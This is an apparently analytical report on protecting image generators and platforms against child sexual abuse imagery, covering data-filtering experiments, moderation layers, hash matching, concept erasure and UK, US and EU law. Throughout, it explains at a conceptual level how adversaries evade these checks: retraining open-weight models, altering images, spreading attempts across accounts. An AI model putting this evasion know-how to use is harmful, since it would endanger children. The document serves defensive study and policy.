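The extra attempts might matter more on a closed-weight service that monitors for misuse. If the service caught one attempt in five, an adversary would have a 64% chance of making two attempts undetected but only a 7% chance of making twelve. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, without monitoring, and they warn that adversaries can spread their attempts over several accounts.

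Filtering also changed the pictures, which the number of attempts doesn't measure. With the team's own prompts, raters judged the children from the unfiltered models to be between seven and eight years old on average, and those from the filtered models about 15. Both ages count as children under the team's definition, but the filtered models had evidently lost much of their ability to depict younger children. Further training narrowed the gap to roughly three years.

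Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective for commercial models, because filtering a larger collection leaves more images of children behind and larger models generalise better. The lower numbers for LAION-Face fit this prediction but support it only weakly, because LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the detector missed about twice as large a share of the children in it.

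A much better detector might still help. In Kale and colleagues' experiment with blond people and eyeglasses, the model combined the two reliably only when it had enough training images, and they ask whether removing, say, 99.9% of the unwanted images would be sufficient. In a collection of a billion images with the same proportion of children as CC3M, that would leave about 70,000 images of children. This is seven times the number left in the filtered CC3M, but less than 0.01% of the collection, compared with 0.6%. Nobody yet knows whether the number or the share matters more.

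### A concept the model had never seen

Even a perfect detector would not protect an open-weight model. To show this, the team needed a concept that was certainly missing from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They prompted the model with the character's name and 20 descriptions of it, and never got a picture of the character.

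They then trained the model further on pictures of Sprigatito and asked for the character wearing glasses, which it produced in 87 of 100 pictures. "Gatito" is Spanish for "kitten", so the name might have helped. But when the team scrambled the letters into a meaningless word and repeated the experiment, they still succeeded 85 times.

This differs from the resurgence of erased concepts, where training on unrelated pictures brings back something the model had retained. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had retained nothing of Sprigatito, so it had to learn the character from the new pictures. Its general skill then allowed it to make changes such as adding glasses to the character. In this respect, filtering achieved the complete absence that erasure methods aim for, but only for as long as nobody changed the weights.

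A model that knows cats and cartoons can probably learn to draw a cartoon cat easily. A model that knows adults may also learn to draw children easily, and pictures of children are not hard to find. The team also adapted models to depict particular child actors, whom the models could not draw beforehand. Filtering the training data made no significant difference to whether raters recognised the actors.

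Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models is better supported, because it holds even if detectors improve. The conclusion about closed-weight models is based on 2025 detectors and fairly small models. It also assumes that customers cannot train the model further, though some companies let them.

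### Losing playgrounds

Pictures of children also show other things, so removing these pictures changes what a model learns about parents, toys and schools. The team prompted the models with "playground", "woman" and "mother", 50 times each. Filtering LAION-Face made playgrounds harder to generate, probably because a playground picture with a face in it usually shows a child. Filtering CC3M did not have this effect, since more than half of its pictures contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained.

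Mothers became easier to generate in some cases after filtering, perhaps because the filtered data showed them without children, which left the model less to learn. The generated mothers also looked older. The filtered LAION-Face models produced more paintings and other stylised pictures of women and mothers, and fewer that looked like photographs.

The detector's many false positives might explain these changes, so the team trained two more models with stricter detectors that flagged far fewer harmless images. This fixed two of the problems with LAION-Face but created new ones with CC3M, where playgrounds appeared less often and mothers looked more stylised. Filtering caused almost no significant change in an overall measure of image quality, so a developer who relied on that measure would have missed most of these changes.

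A larger collection would probably contain enough playgrounds for the model to learn them despite the filter. It would not necessarily correct the model's picture of mothers, because the filter would still remove some kinds of mother more often than others.

### Are glasses a fair substitute?

The team chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child. Glasses also keep the basic structure of the problem, in which the model combines a child with something it learned elsewhere.

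The likeness is limited. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and the test covered only clothed children whose faces were visible. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ for the two. If the combination needed for CSAM is harder to generate, a filter could offer some protection against it even if it fails with glasses, so the figure of twelve attempts does not estimate how many an offender would need.

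The experiment may also exaggerate how much filtering adds beyond the removal of illegal images. Ordinary web collections almost certainly contain some children in glasses, so the unfiltered models could learn that combination directly. A developer who had already removed all CSAM, however, would start from a model never trained on the prohibited combination.

The Sprigatito result depends less on the choice of stand-in, because it concerns whether someone can teach a model a missing concept at all. For closed-weight models, a more complex stand-in would be more informative, but the team notes that it might require larger training datasets, since even the unfiltered model must be able to draw it. Creţu told Koltermann that researchers need better stand-ins and that companies should publish their own test results.

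### Who may test for the real thing

Kale and colleagues set out what different organisations may lawfully do with CSAM, mainly under US law.

| Activity | AI developers | Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the material | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Use its hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on it | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | Yes |

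Developers have the models and the expertise, but they are not allowed to prompt a model for CSAM to test whether a filter worked. Hotlines can give others limited, secure access to known material for building detectors, but they are not allowed to run that test either. The police are allowed to, though Kale and colleagues doubt that police forces always have the money or the technical skill. The paper accepts these restrictions as necessary and recommends that lawmakers create a secure way for vetted institutions to test models.

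The UK government has proposed a legal defence for authorised testers who check AI models for child abuse imagery. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether an improvement worked. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought more was needed.

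The bill, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers create the defence through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The defence will protect testers only once the regulations are in force and they have authorisation. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, explains that only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister's promise of strict conditions and oversight. A government memorandum published by UK Parliament adds that authorised testers who seriously breach the safety conditions might face a criminal fine.

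The same law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, also addresses the adaptation that filtering cannot prevent. Making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to produce child sexual abuse images will carry up to five years in prison, though the offence still had no start date in August 2026. The government's factsheet on the Act says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers, and that ministers will be able to let testers possess such models to study them.

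Authorised testers could measure r for the prohibited material itself, which would settle much of the argument about glasses. But they could not try every prompt, and a British authorisation would not protect a company that ran the same test in the United States.

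## The layers that moderation practice uses

Large platforms run several checks on uploads, roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive, and each check is mainly meant to catch what the earlier ones miss. Human review, appeals, reports to the authorities and shared hash lists are further layers that deal with whatever those checks flag.

### From an upload to a flag

| Check | What it finds | What gets past it |
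|---|---|---|
| Exact hash matching | Unchanged copies of listed files | Any copy that someone has edited, resized or converted |
| Perceptual hash matching | Copies with modest edits | Heavily or deliberately altered copies, and new material |
| Classifier | New pictures that resemble its training examples | Unusual pictures, and any that score below its cut-off |
| Account and behaviour signals | Accounts that behave suspiciously, whatever they upload | New accounts and careful users |
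| User reports | Anything a person sees and objects to | Exchanges in which everyone involved wants the material |

Platforms run exact matching first because it is fast and almost never flags an innocent picture. They can block those matches automatically and save the slower checks for everything else. They then use perceptual matching to look for edited copies.

For new material, platforms need a classifier, a program trained to estimate how likely a picture is to belong to a category such as CSAM. Image generators have made this layer more important. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512 respectively.

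Classifiers tend to produce more wrong flags than correct ones because prohibited pictures are such a small share of uploads. Suppose a billion uploads include 2,000 prohibited pictures that are not on any list. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000 would produce 1,600 correct flags and about a million wrong ones. The platform could raise the cut-off to reduce the wrong flags, but would then miss more of the 2,000. Or it could use other information, such as the account's history, to decide which flags to examine first.

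Account signals can help even when the platform cannot see the pictures. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge an encrypted group by its profile picture, its description or its use of coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom accepts that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The evidence is also less direct than a matching picture, because the platform infers what people share from how they describe themselves.

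User reports work in encrypted chats too, since the recipient can read the message and report it. But they depend on someone objecting. If two offenders exchange a new picture in an encrypted chat, it may pass every check in the table, and the police would have to find them another way.

### What human review can correct

A reviewer looks at a flagged picture and decides whether it is prohibited. This corrects false positives but not false negatives, because unflagged pictures never reach the reviewer.

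Suppose a billion uploads include 10,000 copies of known abuse pictures. Hash matching finds 8,000 of them and also flags 1,000 innocent pictures. Reviewers then judge 99% of both groups correctly.

| | After matching | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures found | 8,000 | 7,920 |
| Prohibited pictures missed | 2,000 | 2,080 |
| Innocent pictures flagged | 1,000 | 10 |

Review removes almost all the false accusations, but reviewers also wrongly clear 80 real pictures, which slightly raises the number missed. Any layer that must confirm a match before the platform acts has this effect. For example, Apple's planned threshold of 30 matches and its second hash function could only remove accounts from those the first hash had flagged.

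The detection checks combine in the opposite way, since a flag from any one of them is enough. Adding a check therefore reduces missed pictures but increases wrong flags. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of innocent pictures, together they wrongly flag about 3%. A platform that adds checks usually needs more reviewers too.

Platforms act on some matches before a reviewer sees them. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, one advantage of hash matching is that a platform can remove a picture without anyone having to see it. This spares moderators from looking at abuse imagery and stops the picture sooner. Automatic removal is reasonable for exact matches but riskier for perceptual matches at a loose threshold. A platform could also block a match automatically but have someone check it before closing the account or reporting its owner.

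An appeal can correct mistakes that survive review, because the account's owner may know something the reviewer did not, such as who is in a family photograph. Companies can also use successful appeals to estimate their error rate, but this tends to make the rate look too low. Suppose a company removes a million pictures and restores 1,000 on appeal, a rate of 0.1%. If only one in ten wrongly affected users appealed, the real rate would be 1%. People may not appeal because they don't know how, have lost access to the account or are afraid of drawing attention to the accusation.

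The error rate also depends on what the company divides by. In the table's example, hash matching wrongly flags only one upload in a million, yet 1,000 of its 9,000 flags, or 11%, are wrong. The first figure matters to an ordinary user wondering whether a photograph will cause trouble, and the second to a reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag. Neither figure includes the 2,000 missed pictures, and the company cannot find those through appeals either, since nobody appeals against a picture staying online.

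### Reports to the authorities and shared lists

US companies send their legally required reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which makes them available to the police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. More than 5,700 came from victims themselves, over twice as many as in 2024. The totals do not show how much automatic checks found, because a company may also file a report after a user complains.

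More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but only slightly more than 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of the total. A company that files few reports may have little abuse on its service, or it may not be looking for it.

A report is useful to the police only if it helps them find someone. More than 10% of the companies' reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Improving the reports would help these children more than adding to their number, because investigators have to find the urgent cases among millions of others.

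Hash matching helps with this sorting. NCMEC's staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, and its software now recognises those files when they arrive again, so staff can spend their time on newer pictures. NCMEC can also add files that its analysts confirm as CSAM to the list it shares with companies. Many other services can then recognise a picture that a classifier or a user found on one service, but the list cannot help them catch a picture that nobody has found yet.

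Victims can also start the process through NCMEC's Take It Down service, which received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 pictures and videos. NCMEC also contacts companies directly when it learns where an abusive picture of a child is located. It sent more than 172,000 of these notices during the year, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material. Anyone can copy a picture in that time, which is one reason to check uploads before they appear.

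### The legal position at the end of 2026

The law affects which of these layers a platform uses. In Britain, Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that a provider can take to meet its duties under the Online Safety Act. According to Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a ministerial statement of 16 November, besides extending hash matching for known CSAM, the latest amendments recommend three measures for relevant services:

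- They should use automatic tools to find CSAM that nobody has identified before.
- They should ban users who generate, share or upload such material.
- They should also use hash matching against illegal terrorist material.

Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the final codes. Martin expects this to happen in February 2027.

Martin also describes the limits of the new measures. The measure on previously unidentified material applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly. Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images, and it dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. The bans have exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report an unwanted abuse picture. Without such exceptions, someone could get another person banned by sending them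 one.

Ofcom says it has no power under the Act to regulate devices, so the codes do not require client-side scanning. A separate part of the Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has met them.

Britain is also extending hash matching to intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended this in May for certain services and suggests using a database such as StopNCII's. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the measures in place. The government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* specifies perceptual matching, so the measure covers edited copies as well as identical ones.

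Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, has required platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, whether the picture is real or AI-made. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Exact matching can find many of these copies, but an edited copy may require another request. The Act does not require platforms to check uploads before anyone complains.

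US law does not require companies to search for CSAM either, but since the REPORT Act of 2024 they must also report attempts to entice children online and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the new law. The number of reports can therefore rise without a similar rise in the crimes.

EU law allows companies to scan private messages voluntarily but does not require it, and even the extension of that permission was contested. B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026) reports that most of the European Parliament members who voted on 9 July opposed the extension. It passed anyway because rejecting it required at least 360 votes.

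Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable from November, according to which at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming. The Parliament would allow searches only for known material and only among specific users. It also wants prior approval, which would come from a judge according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The Parliament's version would allow hash matching on a small number of people's messages and bar classifiers from private messages. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content from the rules.

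The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks is scheduled for 8 December. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against scanning, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate checks. O’Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF had told the Irish government, which is chairing the talks, that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed without delay.

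### The same layers at an AI developer

AI developers have built a similar sequence around their image generators. The Safety by Design principles, which Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published in 2024, cover developing a model, deploying it, and then maintaining it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the companies that made voluntary commitments to follow them.

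During development, a company tries to keep abuse imagery out of the training data and, as far as the law allows, tests whether the model can produce it. Even a model trained on well-filtered data may combine permitted concepts into a prohibited one, so the service also checks each request. A prompt filter can refuse an explicit request but may miss one phrased in harmless-sounding words. An output classifier examines the finished picture regardless of the prompt. If the classifier also misses the violation, repeated suspicious requests may still draw attention to the account.

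Many generators also let users upload a picture and change it. The company can use hash matching to compare the upload with a list of known material before the model processes it. This check does not help when someone uploads an ordinary photograph of a child and asks for a sexual version, so the service still needs to check the prompt and the output.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives some idea of what these layers find. Of the 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI that NCMEC received in 2025, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services. These concerned possible CSAM in training data and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Other companies' reports included more than 12,000 about CSAM in training data. Such checks can help a developer clean a dataset even if they do not lead the police to an offender or a victim.

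The table shows the reports about people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

| What the user did | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Used AI on an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Uploaded a file and used text prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |

About 96% of these reports involved an uploaded file. Companies can match an upload against a list, but they can't do that with a written request for a new picture, so the figure doesn't show that offenders nearly always start from an existing picture. The reports also underrepresent open-weight models, the source of most AI-generated abuse material, because someone who runs one at home has no provider to report them.

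Companies are also poor at identifying AI-generated material in their reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled only about 11,000 that way. NCMEC considers the label critical for deciding which reports to investigate first. An entirely artificial image calls for a different response from a photograph of a child in danger, though AI-generated material can also show real victims.

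Some AI companies' reports have also been hard to use because they did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place. This was true of more than half of the 2025 reports from Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC says that Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

Most of these layers belong to the service around the model, so they disappear when a developer publishes the weights.

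| Layer | Closed-weight service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data and concept erasure | Remain in place unless customers can train the model | Remain until someone trains the model further |
| Prompt and output checks | Run on every request | The user can leave them out |
| Matching of uploaded pictures | Runs before the model processes the picture | The developer never receives the picture |
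| Account monitoring, bans and reports | The developer can link requests to an account | The developer has no accounts to monitor |
| Repairs after release | Apply to every later request | Do not reach copies that people already have |

A company that offers an open-weight model through its own app can add these checks back, but only for people who use the app. Websites that host model files can refuse those adapted to produce abuse imagery, and Safety by Design asks them to host models responsibly. If someone shares a generated picture on a platform, the platform's own checks may catch it, but if the picture shows a real child, the harm has already begun by then.

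### Three layers that each miss 20%

Combining imperfect checks can greatly reduce the number of prohibited pictures that get through. Suppose three layers each miss 20% of them. If the misses are independent, the share that passes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that two of the layers always miss the same pictures. They work like a single layer, so the share becomes

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

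Out of 10,000 prohibited pictures, 80 would get through in the first case and 400 in the second. If all three layers missed the same pictures, 2,000 would get through, the same number as with one layer.

Moderation layers often miss the same pictures. Exact and perceptual matching both fail on new material, so using both does not help there. Similarly, a prompt filter and an erasure method that targets a concept's name may both fail when a prompt avoids the name. An output classifier is more likely to make different mistakes because it examines the picture. A company choosing another layer should therefore check which pictures the existing layers miss. It should also test all the layers together, because multiplying their separately measured miss rates is likely to make the system look safer than it is.

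Even a correct average for the whole system describes only the pictures in the test. If most of them are unchanged reposts, the average is a poor guide to how well the system stops someone who keeps altering a picture until it passes. Suppose each altered version has an independent 0.8% chance of getting past all three layers. The formula that Creţu and colleagues used to count attempts then gives a 95% chance of at least one success after 373 versions, or after 74 if the pass rate is 4%. The adversary needs one success and can discard every failure, so the system's miss rate for the version they finally upload may be close to 100%.

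This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is realistic only for someone who can test copies of all the layers in private. On a real platform, the first attempt would almost certainly fail and might get the adversary's account banned. Bans and reports therefore strengthen the other layers by limiting how often an adversary can try.

Human review and user reports have the further advantage that nobody can download a copy of them to test against. But reviewers see only what another layer or a person has flagged, and users can report a picture only after receiving it.

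## Does the lesson carry over? The argument premise by premise

Platforms rarely rely on hash matching alone, because they know how it fails. The case for treating concept erasure with the same caution is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Matching and erasure each block a region of a numerical representation, and this region only approximates what people mean by the prohibited content.
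2. Some inputs fall outside the region and still deliver that content.
3. A motivated adversary can find such inputs at low cost.
4. Therefore, neither safeguard can be the only barrier against a motivated adversary.

For matching, the region is the set of hashes close enough to a listed one, and for erasure it is the set of inputs for which the developer changed the model's response. Researchers have tested parts of this argument for one safeguard or the other, but we know of no published work that applies it to both. The comparison and the two thought experiments below are therefore our own reasoning.

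### Named files and concepts without edges

One could object that a hash list does not approximate a vague concept. The software only has to determine whether an upload is a copy of a listed picture, and a person can usually tell by comparing the two.

A concept is much harder to define. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses a developer who wants a model that cannot draw Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures from the training data would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing comic books, spiders and everything red and blue might work, but the model would lose far more than Spiderman. The developer has to stop somewhere in between, and no technical rule determines where.

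They give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but included personal photographs of the kind people take at Disney World. When prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model still drew something resembling him.

The first premise therefore fits erasure better than matching, at least if matching aims to find copies. A hash list closely approximates "copies of these pictures" but is a very poor approximation of "abuse imagery", which also includes abuse pictures that nobody has listed.

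The premise might also not apply to erasure. If a developer destroyed a model's ability to depict a concept, there would be no blocked region for an input to fall outside. Most erasure methods do not seem to achieve this, since researchers have recovered the supposedly erased concepts. Even a developer who could remove a concept completely would first have to approximate it with a choice of words or pictures. Targeting the word "vehicle", for example, may leave bicycles untouched.

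This choice is hardest when the unwanted ability comes from combining harmless concepts. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, but deleting all of high-school chemistry would be far too broad. The same problem arises when an image generator combines its concepts of children and adult pornography.

### Inputs that still deliver the content

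Few people dispute the second premise for hash matching. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists deliberate alteration to hide harmful pictures as one of the method's limitations. Preneel (2026) writes in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* that he and his colleagues reported their attacks on PhotoDNA to Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft replied that such systems were not meant to provide cryptographic guarantees, and called malicious manipulation "a widely recognized limitation in this field".

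The evidence for erasure is less uniform. Gradient ascent and *VisualErase* resisted most or all of the recovery attempts researchers made. If the second premise means that every erased model has inputs that bring the concept back, these methods may be counterexamples. But no test covers every input, and earlier methods looked secure until someone tried a different kind of input. The premise follows from the design of hash matching, which discards detail and tolerates only limited change, but for erasure it is a generalisation from the methods researchers have broken so far. A better method could prove it wrong.

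Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Bogen and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues on "ununlearning", in which a user puts the erased knowledge into the prompt and the model uses it as if it had never been removed. That work is about knowledge in general, but an image generator that accepts uploads has a similar weakness. It might be unable to draw a particular person but still able to edit a photograph of them.

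Such outside information complicates recovery experiments, but it matters much less for this argument, because a prohibited picture does the same harm whether the information in it came from the model or the user.

### What a way through costs

How hard it is to get past either safeguard depends largely on whether an adversary can test attempts in private. When Madden and colleagues limited the number of queries, they found the common hash functions fairly robust. Critics of matching also accept that servers have an advantage here. Preneel considers secrecy compatible with matching by service providers but not with client-side scanning. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report by 14 security researchers, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks that detect prohibited content. The only real defence they know against people extracting such a network's contents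 is to run it on a trusted server and stop answering when the queries look suspicious.

Most offenders may never try to evade a hash check. Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, told Fairbrother that platforms had sent NCMEC more than 20 million reports in the previous year, and that PhotoDNA was responsible for well over 90% of them. Matches on that scale would be impossible if everyone altered their files. This limits how many people the conclusion applies to, but it doesn't refute the third premise, which concerns only motivated adversaries.

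Farid also argued that matching catches more than the listed pictures, because offenders tend to hold hundreds or thousands of files. A single match can justify a warrant to search the rest, and investigators can then add new pictures to the list. Suppose that only 10 of the pictures someone uploads are on the list, and that matching independently finds 80% of listed pictures. The chance that all 10 go unnoticed is

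0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million

Large collections are a problem even for a skilled adversary. If someone alters 1,000 listed pictures and each has a 99.9% chance of escaping, the chance that all of them escape is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%

So at least one picture would probably match, unless the person has a copy of the hash function and can check every picture before uploading it.

Someone recovering an erased concept from a model on their own computer has to succeed only once, and failed attempts have little consequence, whereas someone uploading a collection has to get every picture past the check. A restored model can also make any number of new pictures, while altering a picture gets only that one past a check. The model's owner can then share it with people who could not have restored it themselves.

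| Safeguard | Can an adversary test in private? | What one success provides | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on a server | Only with a copy of the hash function | One picture that passes | List the altered picture, or change the function |
| Matching on the user's device | Yes | One picture that passes | The same, through a software update |
| Erased closed-weight model | No, unless a similar model is public | An input that may work again | Block the input, repair the model or ban the user |
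| Erased open-weight model | Yes | A reusable input or a restored model | Publish a better version, but old copies remain |

The third premise is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weakest for services that keep everything on their own servers. A platform can also update its list, whereas a developer cannot recall published weights, as the last column shows. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, notes that people kept using early diffusion models, which had few safety controls, after the developers released versions with more.

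### A perfect hash and endless new pictures

A perfect hash function would recognise every copy of a listed picture, however much someone had altered it, and would never match anything else. But if someone used an image generator to make prohibited pictures and never uploaded the same one twice, the function would find none of them, because none would be on the list.

The matching system has failed even though its region contains exactly the copies it should, and the adversary needed no special skill.

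Farid describes the practical version of this problem in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. He says matching works "fairly well" for abuse images of real children. But he doubts that it can keep up with AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, since someone whose picture is blocked "can make 100 more in the next 30 seconds". At that rate, one person could make 288,000 pictures a day, and in about 51 days could make as many as the 14.6 million files that NCMEC's staff labelled in 2025. Farid's rate is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows why analysts could not list such pictures as fast as people can make them.

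A perfect hash would still be valuable. Farid told Fairbrother that he and his colleagues designed PhotoDNA to spare victims the continued circulation of their pictures, not to put people in jail. Recognising each copy serves that purpose, whatever image generators produce elsewhere.

Concept erasure is meant to act before a new picture exists, which hash matching cannot do, so its resemblance to hash matching is not a reason to abandon it. Farid would intervene further upstream, at the companies that host the tools, the app stores that distribute them and the payment firms that make them profitable. He also wants the makers of harmful products to face lawsuits.

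### A perfectly erased model and its owner

Suppose an erasure method completely destroys a model's ability to depict a concept and leaves its other abilities intact. No prompt, starting noise or unfinished picture brings the concept back. If the developer publishes the weights, someone could still download them, collect pictures of the concept and train the model on them until the ability returns.

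The second premise is false here, because no input makes the published model produce the concept. The erasure still fails to stop this person. The Sprigatito experiment suggests that such retraining is realistic, since a model learned to draw a character that was not in its training data. Pfefferkorn reports some evidence that communities trading abuse images had retrained diffusion models, sometimes on pictures of existing victims. Companies' terms of use often forbid this, but nobody can fully enforce them once people have the model.

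The argument is incomplete because an adversary can change the system instead of finding an input that gets past it. Client-side scanning has the same weakness. Abelson and colleagues note that if each app does its own scanning, a motivated group can move to another app, while the general public stays and loses privacy. People can switch apps without knowing anything about hashes, just as they can retrain a model without knowing how its developer erased a concept. In both cases, the adversary succeeds because they control the device or the weights, so a better hash function or erasure method would not stop them.

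The result is different if the developer keeps the perfectly erased model on a server and doesn't let customers train it or upload pictures. Erasure could then be the only barrier the service needs against that concept, which contradicts the argument's conclusion. A perfect hash could never be enough on its own, because it does nothing about new pictures. Perfect erasure could therefore protect a service more fully than perfect matching. But nobody could test enough inputs to confirm that the erasure was perfect, so a cautious developer would keep the other checks.

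### What defenders and critics of matching disagree about

None of the main defenders of hash matching presents it as sufficient on its own. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) describes it as a way to limit the redistribution of harmful media, and *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (Ofcom, 2022) describes it as a possible "primary means" of detecting known illegal images. These are claims about usefulness, so evasion by a skilled adversary doesn't disprove them.

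The sharper disagreement is about whether to extend matching to people's own devices. In IWF's *Encryption Vs. Privacy* (2022), Farid calls the choice between privacy and children's safety a "false choice" and urges Apple to revive its plan. He argues that people already accept scans for spam and viruses, which use the same basic technology. The IWF also supports checks before encryption. Its *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* describes preventing uploads as key to stopping the spread of abuse images while protecting privacy.

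Abelson and colleagues reply that antivirus software protects the device's owner, while client-side scanning works against them. This matters for the argument about adversaries because an offender has a reason to disable a scanner that might report them, unlike someone who wants to avoid viruses. The antivirus comparison may answer a complaint about inconsistency, but it does not show that scanning would work equally well against someone who controls the device.

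Abelson and colleagues also argue that secrecy conflicts with accountability, because the public can't check what a secret list or detection model targets. They fear that governments would extend scanning to other material, since only policy would prevent it. Farid dismisses such predictions because they have not come true in more than ten years of using PhotoDNA. That record comes mostly from scanning on companies' servers. A scanner on every phone could search files that people never upload, so the record is weaker evidence about client-side scanning.

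Preneel is blunter about the EU's plans to scan private messages: "It does not work." He cites false positives, false negatives and how easily the system can be evaded. He also presents an estimate of what would happen if a system based on NeuralHash checked the selfies of everyone in the EU, assuming an average of 597 selfies per person each year.

| Matches needed before a report | People falsely reported in the first year |
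|---|---|
| 1 | 406 million |
| 3 | 185 million |
| 5 | 39 million |
| 10 | 69,000 |

These figures are a strong argument against reporting people automatically after one or two matches. They are less relevant to a system with human review, which Farid considers the proper protection against mistakes. He called Apple's threshold of 30 matches "preposterously high" and would have had a person check the images after one or two. With error rates like those in Preneel's table, however, strangers would then see the private photographs of hundreds of millions of people. Farid assumed about one error in a billion or more, and said that nobody should use the technology if the rate were one in a thousand.

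Preneel would limit scanning to the private messages of people already under suspicion. His verdict is fair if the goal is to stop determined offenders or to scan everyone's phone without serious mistakes, but it is too strong for matching in general, because matching on servers finds many unaltered copies.

### What unlearning can promise

Bogen and colleagues use "machine unlearning" for a wider set of methods than concept erasure. Some remove the influence of particular training data, usually by training a new model without it. Others suppress unwanted outputs, either by changing the model or by adding filters around it. Bogen and colleagues argue that developers often confuse these aims. Suppressing an output leaves the data behind it in place, and a model may still produce something similar after that data is removed.

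They also warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the same mistake about computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A single-purpose device such as a toaster can't help anyone design a bioweapon, but it has few other uses either. A general-purpose machine is useful because people can adapt it to tasks its makers did not foresee, but some of those tasks are harmful. An image generator is narrower than a computer, but it is also useful because it can combine familiar things in new ways.

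Bogen and colleagues thought technical methods were unlikely to improve significantly soon. The results of *VisualErase* now make that forecast look somewhat too pessimistic for concept erasure. Their conceptual objections don't depend on the forecast, though. Better erasure would not help a developer decide where a concept ends or control what people do with harmless-looking pictures.

They advise judging developers by reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. A regulator might expect a company to remove specific data and suppress related outputs, but not seek a massive fine if the model still sometimes produced something close. They compare this with a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court on the right to be forgotten. The ruling required Google to remove certain search results in EU countries and to take measures to prevent people there from reaching the links or "at the very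 least, seriously discourage" them.

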